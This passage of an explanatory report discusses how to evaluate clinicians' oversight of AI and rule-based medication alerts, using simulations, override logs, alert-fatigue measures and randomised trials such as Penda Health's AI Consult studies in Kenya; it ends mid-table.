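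The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. On the other hand, Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to withhold. A real system has to predict which of its answers are wrong, so it would let some errors through. If the nursing home's AI sometimes cannot read a chart, the simulation should include a few doses marked "not checked", to see whether nurses treat them as approved.

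### Physicians at a review screen

At Google, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) studied a full approval gate in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They adapted AMIE, a medical chatbot, to question patients by text without giving medical advice. AMIE then drafted a clinical note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician could read the conversation, edit any part of the draft, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

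Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and 20 experienced physicians reviewed drafts by the AI and by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors working under the same rules. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each draft. They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study.

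Independent evaluators judged that the physicians' edits to the AI's drafts did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%. The physicians corrected details that the AI had made up, but many of their other edits shortened the text.

Seven of the reviewers later rated their effort on a modified NASA-TLX and gave interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they felt each note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing office. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they wanted other options, such as phoning the patient or arranging emergency care. The reviewers still rated the experience of overseeing the AI as fair or better in 80% of cases. People can find a review screen acceptable and work hard at it without improving the result much.

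The study has no planted errors of known severity. A physician who approved a sound draft without reading it would therefore get the same quality score as one who checked every line. Adding a dangerous drug interaction to one draft in 20 would distinguish the two.

### SimClinician: a simulation without people

Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 22.9 percentage points. The researchers generated 480,000 simulated cases from 276 recorded interviews. "Synthetic psychologists", short sets of rules with some randomness, accepted, raised, lowered or deferred each assessment in place of real psychologists.

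The rise in acceptance follows from the simulation's rules. The program assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random. The confirmation step then changes an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability is below a set threshold. The step could therefore only increase acceptance, and a higher threshold would have increased it more. The paper presents the increase as a gain in reliability, but accepting the AI's output is an improvement only when the AI is right.

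The reported decision time has the same problem. Ninety-five per cent of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to read a sentence or weigh a diagnosis. The figure measures the software's speed, so it cannot support the paper's conclusion that confirmation places almost no burden on clinicians.

Such a testbed can check that every button works and that the log records each decision. It can also calculate the consequences of an assumption, such as how many doses would be late if a fifth of nurses phoned the manager before overriding. It provides no evidence about whether a control feels supportive, obstructive, intuitive or burdensome. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend labelling the results as computer-generated and running pilots with clinicians before wider use.

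### What to record besides accuracy

Two designs with the same sensitivity can feel very different to use. Researchers should record how long the nurse takes to act after each hold appears. If she overrides a hold after two seconds and its message takes eight seconds to read, she probably did not read all of it. If the study compares designs A and B, the time before she starts typing matters more than the total time, because B adds typing.

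Eye-tracking glasses can show what people looked at before deciding. In the intensive care simulation, physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The physicians did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. An explanation panel might therefore do little to help people catch errors. The glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians, and eye tracking can't show whether someone understood what they saw.

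Nurses should also rate their workload after each simulated round. If each nurse tries both designs, in random order, researchers can compare the same nurse's ratings of the two designs instead of comparing ratings from different nurses.

Confidence is worth recording before and after the AI's output appears, because a nurse who is wrong is more likely to ring the pharmacist if unsure. For numerical doses, researchers can also calculate how far the advice moved someone's answer: (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose). A physician who planned 100 ml an hour, saw advice of 300 and ordered 150 moved a quarter of the way. By this measure, unsafe advice influenced Festor's physicians about as much as safe advice, which researchers would have missed if they had asked only whether the physicians would stop the AI.

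Few studies combine trust ratings, observed behaviour and a check of whether trust matches the AI's performance. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Only 17 of the 57 used observed behaviour, and six checked whether trust matched performance. Strong and colleagues recommend collecting all three measures together, under different error rates and levels of time pressure.

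### Limits of simulated errors

Simulations are likely to overestimate how many errors staff catch, because participants expect something to go wrong and will probably check more carefully than they would at work. The AI also failed more often in these studies than most wards would tolerate. A third of the recommendations in the intensive care study were unsafe, and half the cases given to the Pakistani physicians contained errors.

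Simulations involve no real harm, which could bias the results in either direction. A nurse may take less care because no resident can die, or override less often because no resident is in pain. She also doesn't have to face a family or risk blame from a manager.

Alert fatigue is the hardest effect to reproduce in a simulation because it takes months to build up. If 12 nurses share the home's 3,650 holds a year, each handles about 300, compared with eight in the simulation. A nurse may think about the written reason that design B requires in her first week, but type only a full stop by her sixth month. The home could repeat the simulation after six months, with new cases, and compare experienced users with nurses who have just started. If the experienced users' sensitivity has fallen, they have become worse at telling good holds from bad. If only their criterion has changed, they may have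 learned how often the AI is wrong.

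## Reading override rates and other system logs

Logs cover the months of routine use that a simulation cannot reproduce. The nursing home's system records the time of every hold, the dose, what the nurse did next and the reason she entered. It does not record whether the hold was right, and the override rate means little until someone has checked that.

### Six measures and their denominators

Suppose the home exports its log for 30 days, during which the AI checked 15,000 doses and held 300.

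| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds per 100 doses** | 300 holds ÷ 15,000 doses × 100 | 2 |
| **Holds per nurse per shift** (evenings only) | 120 holds ÷ 60 nurse shifts | 2 |
| **Override rate** | 240 overrides ÷ 300 holds | 80% |
| **Time to respond** | Median time from the hold appearing to the nurse's decision | 6 seconds |
| **Usable reason given** | 96 overrides with a reason a pharmacist can understand ÷ 240 overrides | 40% |
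| **Appropriate overrides** | 210 overrides that reviewers judge right ÷ 240 overrides | 88% |

The first two results happen to be equal, but they measure different things. If the home cut its evening staff from two nurses to one, the AI would still hold two doses in every 100, but the remaining nurse would face four holds a shift. The median time should be reported with the longest times. The Saturday painkiller would appear as a 17-minute response, with no sign that the nurse spent nine of those minutes waiting for permission she didn't need.

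Raw alert counts can make staff on a busier shift look careless even when their alert rate is no higher than on other shifts. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) analysed three years of infusion pump records from an American neonatal intensive care unit. About 40% of the alerts came in the evening and 28% at night, but evening nurses also started more infusions, and the number of alerts per 100 starts was almost the same on every shift (4.2 or 4.3).

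Alerts also cluster. Only 2.5% of bags and syringes in that unit set off any alert, but some set off as many as 34, and in one month a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts. The nursing home should therefore count holds per resident as well as in total. If one resident's outdated prescription causes 60 of the 300 holds, a call to his doctor to update it would remove a fifth of them.

No log covers work that people do outside the system. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* that staff at a hospital in Bogotá ran 34% of 35,738 infusions in "basic mode", which bypasses the pump's dose limits. A hospital where more nurses switched to basic mode would record fewer alerts and look safer. Logs are also hard to interpret when a control is rarely used, since a year without a pause could mean that the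 manager never needed one or never found the button.

### What an 80% override rate can hide

Suppose a pharmacist and a senior nurse review all 300 holds and decide which were justified.

| | Justified holds | Unjustified holds | All holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse heeded the hold | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Nurse overrode the hold | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| **Total** | **75** | **225** | **300** |

The nurses overrode 93% of the unjustified holds (210 of 225), which is sound judgement. They also overrode 40% of the justified ones (30 of 75), so about one wrong dose a day went ahead despite a correct warning. A manager may conclude that nurses ignore the AI if she sees only the 80% override rate, or that there is no problem if she sees only that 88% of overrides were appropriate.

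In a second home, nurses might override 80% of holds at random, without reading them. They would override 60 of the 75 justified holds and 180 of the 225 unjustified ones. Their override rate would be the same as in the first home, but their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, would be zero. Reviewers would judge 75% of their overrides appropriate because 75% of the holds were unjustified. The first home's 88% is therefore only 13 points better than chance.

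Reviewers have to examine heeded holds as well as overrides to calculate the 40%. Reviewing all 300 holds at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. The home could instead review a random 60 of the 240 overrides and a random 30 of the 60 heeded holds, then count each reviewed override four times and each reviewed heeded hold twice. This would save 35 hours but make the estimates less certain. Even with all 300 reviewed, the 40% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 51%. The reviewers should also check some of the 14,700 doses that the AI let through, because errors the AI missed do not appear in the log of holds.

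### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers have mostly studied whether overrides are appropriate in prescribing systems with fixed rules. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Typically, a team of doctors, pharmacists or nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience, and then compared the prescriber's stated reason with the patient's chart. "Patient has tolerated this before" might count as appropriate if the chart showed earlier prescriptions without a reaction.

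Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers at the nursing home each call 25% of holds justified, they would agree on 62.5% by chance (0.25² + 0.75²). If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or about 0.79.

Across studies, however, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings alone. Some of the variation must come from differences in the alerts and the patients, but the criteria differed too. A high kappa shows that two people applied the same criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be poor.

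The nursing home's reviewers should judge separately whether the hold was justified and whether the nurse's decision was reasonable given what she knew at the time. They should judge her decision without seeing what happened to the resident afterwards, because a bad outcome makes any decision look worse. The chart is not always enough. For example, a reviewer who relied on the 5 pm entry for the Saturday painkiller would wrongly call the hold justified and the override dangerous. Reviewers will need to ask staff about some cases within a few days, while the staff still remember them.

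### What the stated reasons reveal

Prescribers often give a reason for an override that reviewers cannot assess from the log. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in American primary care, Slight and colleagues (2013) judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. The most common reason, chosen for 44% of overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". A reviewer has to look for a later blood test to find out whether the monitoring happened.

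Many recorded override reasons carry no information, and requiring staff to enter a reason does not ensure that it will be meaningful. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode, and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own text for fewer than one in 200 overridden alerts, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

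Even when staff give an informative reason for an override, they may not be disagreeing with the system. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure warning for patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, a sensible response that was logged as an override. One way around this is to record how the case ended, as the "left in red" rate does for AI Consult in Kenya. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, mentions that nurses used the override function because of queues or because they were confused about when the procedure allowed it.

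The few real comments can still expose faulty rules. At Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, a student reading override comments noticed by chance that some pointed to broken alerts. This led to a systematic study, *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), which found that 62 of the 120 alert rules examined were broken and another 13 could be improved. The study also compared ways of deciding which rules to check first. A simple text classifier, which learns which words tend to accompany broken rules, worked best. Searching for irritated language also worked well and took less effort. Ranking rules by their number of comments was worse than checking them in random order, so a home that investigates only its most commented-on holds could miss the broken ones.

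Sometimes an alert follows its rule but appears at the wrong time. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode one alert about unverified medications 99% of the time, and an expert panel explained that it appeared when doctors opened the medication list before pharmacists had finished their part. Nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. An old diagnosis of depression could trigger it, whatever the reason for the current admission. Retraining these nurses would not have helped, and switching the alert off might have removed a needed check.

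A third alert, about isolating infectious patients, suddenly became much more frequent in April 2023. Technicians found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The log showed when the change happened but not why. Interviews with staff identified several causes, including that the hospitals had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time.

### The study of 13.7 million infusions

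Infusion pumps provide far more log data than any AI system in care, although their dose limits are fixed rules. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Staff programmed 96% of them through the drug library, which contains the limits for each drug. The rates in the table refer to these infusions.

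| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Override rate | Share of "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard limit:** the pump refuses the dose | 2.5 | Cannot override | 68.0% |
| **Soft limit:** the dose is outside the recommended range | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| **Rate change:** the new rate differs from the old one by more than a set percentage | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| **All alerts** | **33.3** | **96.4%** | **100%** |

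The paper's discussion equates a rate of 33.3 alerts per 100 infusions with a third of infusions having an alert. The true share is probably lower, because one infusion can set off many alerts, as the neonatal records show.

Two-thirds of the alerts that staff could override concerned rate changes. A nurse who doubles a drug's rate because a patient's blood pressure is collapsing gets the same warning as one who mistypes the number. Souza and colleagues suggest that many overrides reflect planned changes like the first. That is plausible, but the data don't include the reasons for overrides, the drug names or any review of whether the overrides were appropriate, so the 96.4% override rate could reflect good judgement or widespread neglect.

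A "good catch" in this study is an alert followed by reprogramming, and there was one for every 34.5 infusions on average. The definition includes every hard-limit alert, even though the nurse can't continue with that dose inside the library. If the nurse switched to basic mode and gave the same dose, the alert would still count as a catch. Without the hard-limit alerts, about 136,000 catches remain, or one for every 97 infusions. In these cases, staff could have continued but changed their minds.

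Not every hard-limit alert catches an error, either. When Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of them by hand, 15 were true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had apparently set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly before the infusion. With so few cases, the share of alerts like these five could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. The Bogotá study counted 5,589 hard-limit blocks as prevented harm without reviewing the cases. The blocked doses of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, ranged from 0.9 to 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute; the limit was 0.8. The highest was almost certainly a mistake, but a doctor treating severe shock might have wanted 0.9.

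The 13.7-million-infusion study has seven authors, all employees of the infusion pump maker Baxter, and its data come from a single pump platform. Baxter benefits from a generous definition of a catch, although its researchers also published the unflattering override rate. The data cover 2014 to 2020, and hospitals may have revised their limits since. The 96.4% figure is a poor benchmark for the nursing home's AI, which interrupts 2% of doses and for different reasons.

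### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate response, so a single month's override rate cannot show it, though researchers often treat a high rate as evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an explicit rule for deciding when fatigue is present. They found one, which used the number of alerts, a suspected cause of fatigue, as a stand-in for fatigue itself. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

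Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure. They also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If staff override all types equally often, whatever their relevance, fatigue is a likely explanation. If they override only one type too often, they may be misjudging the risk it warns about, and a clearer warning could help more than fewer warnings.

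The proposed measure is not very sensitive to inattention when most alerts are wrong. The home's nurses respond appropriately to 85% of holds (of 300, they heed 45 justified ones and override 210 unjustified ones). If they stopped reading the holds and overrode them all, that figure would fall only ten points, to 75%. The share of justified holds that nurses heed is a more sensitive measure, since it would fall from 60% to zero. With about 75 justified holds a month, a difference of less than about 16 points between two months could easily be chance, so the home should compare longer periods.

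The study should also follow the same nurses over time, because a decline could otherwise reflect the arrival of new agency staff. Each log entry needs to include the AI model's version number, because an update that doubles the number of unjustified holds will raise the override rate even if the nurses are as careful as before.

When a condition is rare, even an accurate AI can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 brain scans show a haemorrhage. An AI that detects 90% of haemorrhages and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans would produce 27 correct alarms and about 49 false ones. Radiologists would be right to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its alarms, and might become quicker to dismiss the rest.

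In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used such a tool. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. If radiologists trust the AI only when it agrees with them, it will rarely correct their mistakes. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often the radiologists dismissed a correct alarm. Researchers could measure this by combining the tool's logs with a later check of the scans.

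### When logs are used to judge staff

In the same survey, 32.3% of radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. One complained that AI results that arrive late or conflict with the report could "frame" a radiologist. People who expect someone to use the log against them may start making decisions that look good in the log.

Many nurses already work under some form of monitoring. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, reported in September that 65% of nursing professionals in a survey described behavioural tracking. The figure covers monitoring in general and does not measure its effect on patients. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses described the call centres of Kaiser Permanente, an American health company, where they said managers routinely criticise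 nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Seven accounts cannot show how common this is, but the pressure could lead nurses to cut short a caller who struggles to describe chest pain and may need 20 minutes.

A target for the override rate could do similar damage in the nursing home. Nurses with perfect judgement would override all 225 unjustified holds and none of the others, a rate of 75%. If the manager demanded a rate below 50%, even these nurses would have to obey more than 75 unjustified holds a month, and residents would miss or wait for correct doses. Nurses could also meet the target by giving drugs outside the system and recording them later, which would make the log less accurate and could cause new holds.

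Ranking individual nurses by override rate is unfair as well as risky. If 12 nurses share 300 holds a month, each handles about 25. If one overrides 22 (88%) and another 18 (72%), the gap could easily be due to chance, or the first nurse may care for the residents with the most outdated charts.

Before collecting any data, the home should agree with its staff on who can see names and for what purpose. The pharmacist could review cases under code numbers and give the manager only totals for the whole home. The agreement has to state the exceptions, such as suspected theft of opioids. Staff should also hear which holds the supplier has corrected because of their comments, which gives them a reason to write useful comments instead of filler such as "CCCC".

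## Trials in live care

The nursing home's logs record what nurses did after each hold, but not what they would have done without it. A nurse who corrects a dose after a hold might have noticed the mistake anyway. A randomised trial, which assigns nurses by chance to work with or without the interlock, lets researchers separate the effect of the holds from the nurses' own vigilance.

### Whom to randomise

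Randomising residents would be the easiest way to get two similar groups, but each nurse would then meet holds for some residents and not for others. What she learned from the holds would change how she checked everyone's doses, making the two groups look more alike than they should (contamination). Randomising nurses reduces this problem, but several nurses give doses to the same resident, so researchers could compare the nurses' errors but not the residents' falls or hospital admissions. Randomising whole homes allows both comparisons but requires many homes.

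It also takes more residents. People in one home share staff and doctors, so 50 residents of the same home provide less information than 50 residents of different homes. To compensate, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group that shares an allocation, and ρ measures how alike people in the same group are. With 50 residents per home and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the trial needs about twice as many residents as one that randomises them individually.

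*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for errors during a visit, in a chain of Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with the tool and working without it.

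Some contamination was still possible because clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), quotes a clinician who noticed better notes and "a ripple effect on non users of AI". During the 2026 trial, a settings error also briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult.

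### Hard stop, soft stop or shadow mode

A trial's comparison determines what it can show. A trial that compares holds with no holds can show whether holds help at all, while one that compares a hard stop with a soft stop can show whether the hard stop prevents enough extra errors to justify the extra delay.

Running the AI in shadow mode for the control group makes the two groups' logs comparable. The nursing home's nurses heeded 60% of justified holds. If nurses in a shadow group changed 20% of the doses that the AI would have justifiably held, unprompted, the holds would account for only 40 of those 60 percentage points.

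The problem with shadow mode is that nobody sees the warnings it records. Korom and colleagues used it for their comparison group, in which a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died. The hidden system had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and reviewers thought following them might have prevented the lapse in care. A trial in the nursing home could send shadow warnings about the most dangerous errors, such as a tenfold opioid dose, straight to a pharmacist. Residents in the control group would then be safer than under usual care, so the trial would slightly underestimate the benefit of the holds.

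### The warfarin trial

The best-known trial of a prescribing block ended early even though it succeeded on its main measure. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began the trial in 2006 and published the results in 2010. They tested a block on ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

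Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the block a "nearly hard stop". Prescribers could override it only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either the block or the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

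After about six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because treatment had been delayed for four patients in the block group, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that a control group would be unethical.

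The block produced about 85 more desired responses than the control group's rate would have given, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether this benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 changed orders would otherwise have led to a serious bleed, which can't be determined from a count of orders. The ten-minute measure would also count a response as desired if the doctor gave up on ordering the drug for a patient who urgently needed it. A trial of an interlock therefore has to measure harm from delay separately.

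The trial also provides little evidence about what it is like to work with such a block. It produced only 342 alerts, about one for every six clinicians, so few people met the block often enough to grow tired of it. Frequency probably matters a great deal. TechTarget, a trade news site, reports that one study in a 2018 systematic review of hard stops by Powers and colleagues attributed staff's acceptance to how rarely the hard stops appeared. The reviewers saw an important role for hard stops, but warned that unintended consequences are more likely when designers skip user testing and repeated redesign.

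Alerts can cause harms other than delay. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But surgical infections rose after the introduction of one alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. The researchers who studied that alert could have reported a success if they had measured only the length of the courses.

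In the nursing home, a trial should count wrong doses that reach residents and correct doses that are late or missed, and record what happens to residents in each case, such as uncontrolled pain. Where the records allow it, reviewers should judge these events without knowing which group a resident was in.

### Rules for ending a trial early

Researchers should write the stopping rules before the first hold, because after a year of preparing a trial, they are poorly placed to judge how many delays are too many. Suppose the home and several partner homes agree that two serious delays per 1,000 holds would be acceptable. At that rate, six or more in the first 1,000 holds would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so six is a reasonable trigger for pausing the trial.

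That trigger is weak on its own. If the true rate were three times the acceptable rate, the count would have only about a 55% chance of reaching six in the first 1,000 holds. An independent board should therefore also review each serious delay as it happens and be able to suspend the trial after a single death that a hold may have caused.

Agweyu and colleagues had a board of this kind, and researchers had to report serious adverse events to it within 48 hours. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved beneficial. The researchers considered one unnecessary because AI Consult advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. Such rules need care because testing for a benefit five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false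 positive to about 14%.

The plan also has to cover what replaces the interlock. In Pennsylvania, the hospitals could fall back on pharmacists, who phoned prescribers about the drug combination. If the nursing home's nurses had come to rely on the holds, switching them off overnight could itself be dangerous.

### How AI Consult interrupts

AI Consult has the most detailed published record of any AI interlock in live care. Penda Health built it for its clinics on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor beside them.

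The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. The second, from January 2025, runs in the background and checks the notes each time the clinician leaves an important field, such as diagnosis or medication. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a soft stop, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her plan unchanged. In an example from OpenAI, the tool flagged a missing diagnosis of iron-deficiency anaemia, and the clinician added it.

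Korom and colleagues describe several faults that Penda found by testing the tool and watching people use it:

- **Pop-up loops.** Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so it set off a check of the notes the clinician was still typing. The unfinished notes then produced another red alert. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.
- **The missing green tick.** Early versions showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way.
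- **Late advice.** Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and found it awkward to take back.
- **Slow responses.** Once many clinicians used the tool at the same time, answers took much longer to arrive. Testing before launch had missed this, and Penda discovered it by shadowing clinicians at every clinic. After a redesign, the average response took less than three seconds.
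- **Excessive thresholds.** Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history that were real but unrealistic to fill in a busy clinic. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

Penda also asked clinicians to change how they worked. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, when a warning could no longer help.

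In a more serious failure, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, after a visit in which AI Consult had generated several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The alerts were not yet reliably visible and the software did not record acknowledgements, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. A trial log needs separate entries for generating an alert, displaying it and acknowledging it.

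### The "left in red" rate

The 2025 study followed a rollout in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the second version. It covered 39,849 visits by the paper's count, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda's main indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. Clinicians could lower this rate by changing the plan or the notes so that the next check came back yellow or green.

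At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those whose alerts ran in shadow mode, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Without the shadow group, Penda might have taken the same figures as proof that clinicians heeded more than 60% of warnings.

Penda then fixed the slow responses and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers praised people who used the tool well. Clinicians also received their own "left in red" rate and saw which tenth they ranked in among their colleagues, which surprised many of them. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the shadow group.

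Results at the first check also improved in the AI group, where the share of visits with a red result fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group it stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. But the clinicians with the highest "left in red" rates slipped back towards the end, perhaps because they had lost interest in the tool.

### Support or pressure

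A falling "left in red" rate could mean that clinicians found the alerts useful, or that they wanted to climb the ranking. The rate doesn't show which, because AI Consult receives only what the clinician types. A clinician can turn a red alert green by examining the patient again or by adding a sentence to the notes.

The best evidence for support comes from 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Among visits after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In the first month, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The campaign and the faster software were introduced close together, so the study cannot show how much the coaching or ranking contributed.

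Like the alerts, the physicians' ratings were based on the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings also suggest that the ideal rate of visits left in red is well above zero. Physicians found no meaningful treatment error in 32% of visits left in red for treatment, and no meaningful diagnostic error in 54% of those left in red for diagnosis. Yet by the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with AI Consult left no visits in red. They may have been excellent clinicians, or they may have given in to alerts they had good reason to reject. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for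 prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything.

In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents with access to the tool said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with access did not reply. The rating questions covered quality, satisfaction and willingness to recommend the tool, but not pressure. In written comments, some respondents mentioned alert fatigue and advice that kept changing.

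The results suggest support more than pressure, mainly because the physicians' ratings improved as the "left in red" rate fell. Penda could test this by randomly assigning some clinicians to receive their ranking and others to receive only coaching. The ranking would be producing obedience if the ranked clinicians gave in more often than the others to both wrong and right alerts.

### The 2026 randomised trial

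Better notes are useful mainly if they improve patients' health. The 2026 trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group, and a panel of family physicians classified the reported events.

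Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ratio, which accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, favours AI Consult. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If patients there were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

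Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for a tool that clinicians can ignore, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

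The control group may also have been unusually well prepared. The trial began in the same company four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some control clinicians had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. If they had learned from it, as Korom and colleagues suggest, the difference between the groups would shrink.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts a secondary result in its headline. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the AI group. This supports the 2025 findings, but the experts were again judging what clinicians wrote. The tool appeared to add less time than before. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in 2025 clinicians spent 16.4 minutes per visit with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

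### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses. It rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

| | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
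|---|---|---|---|---|
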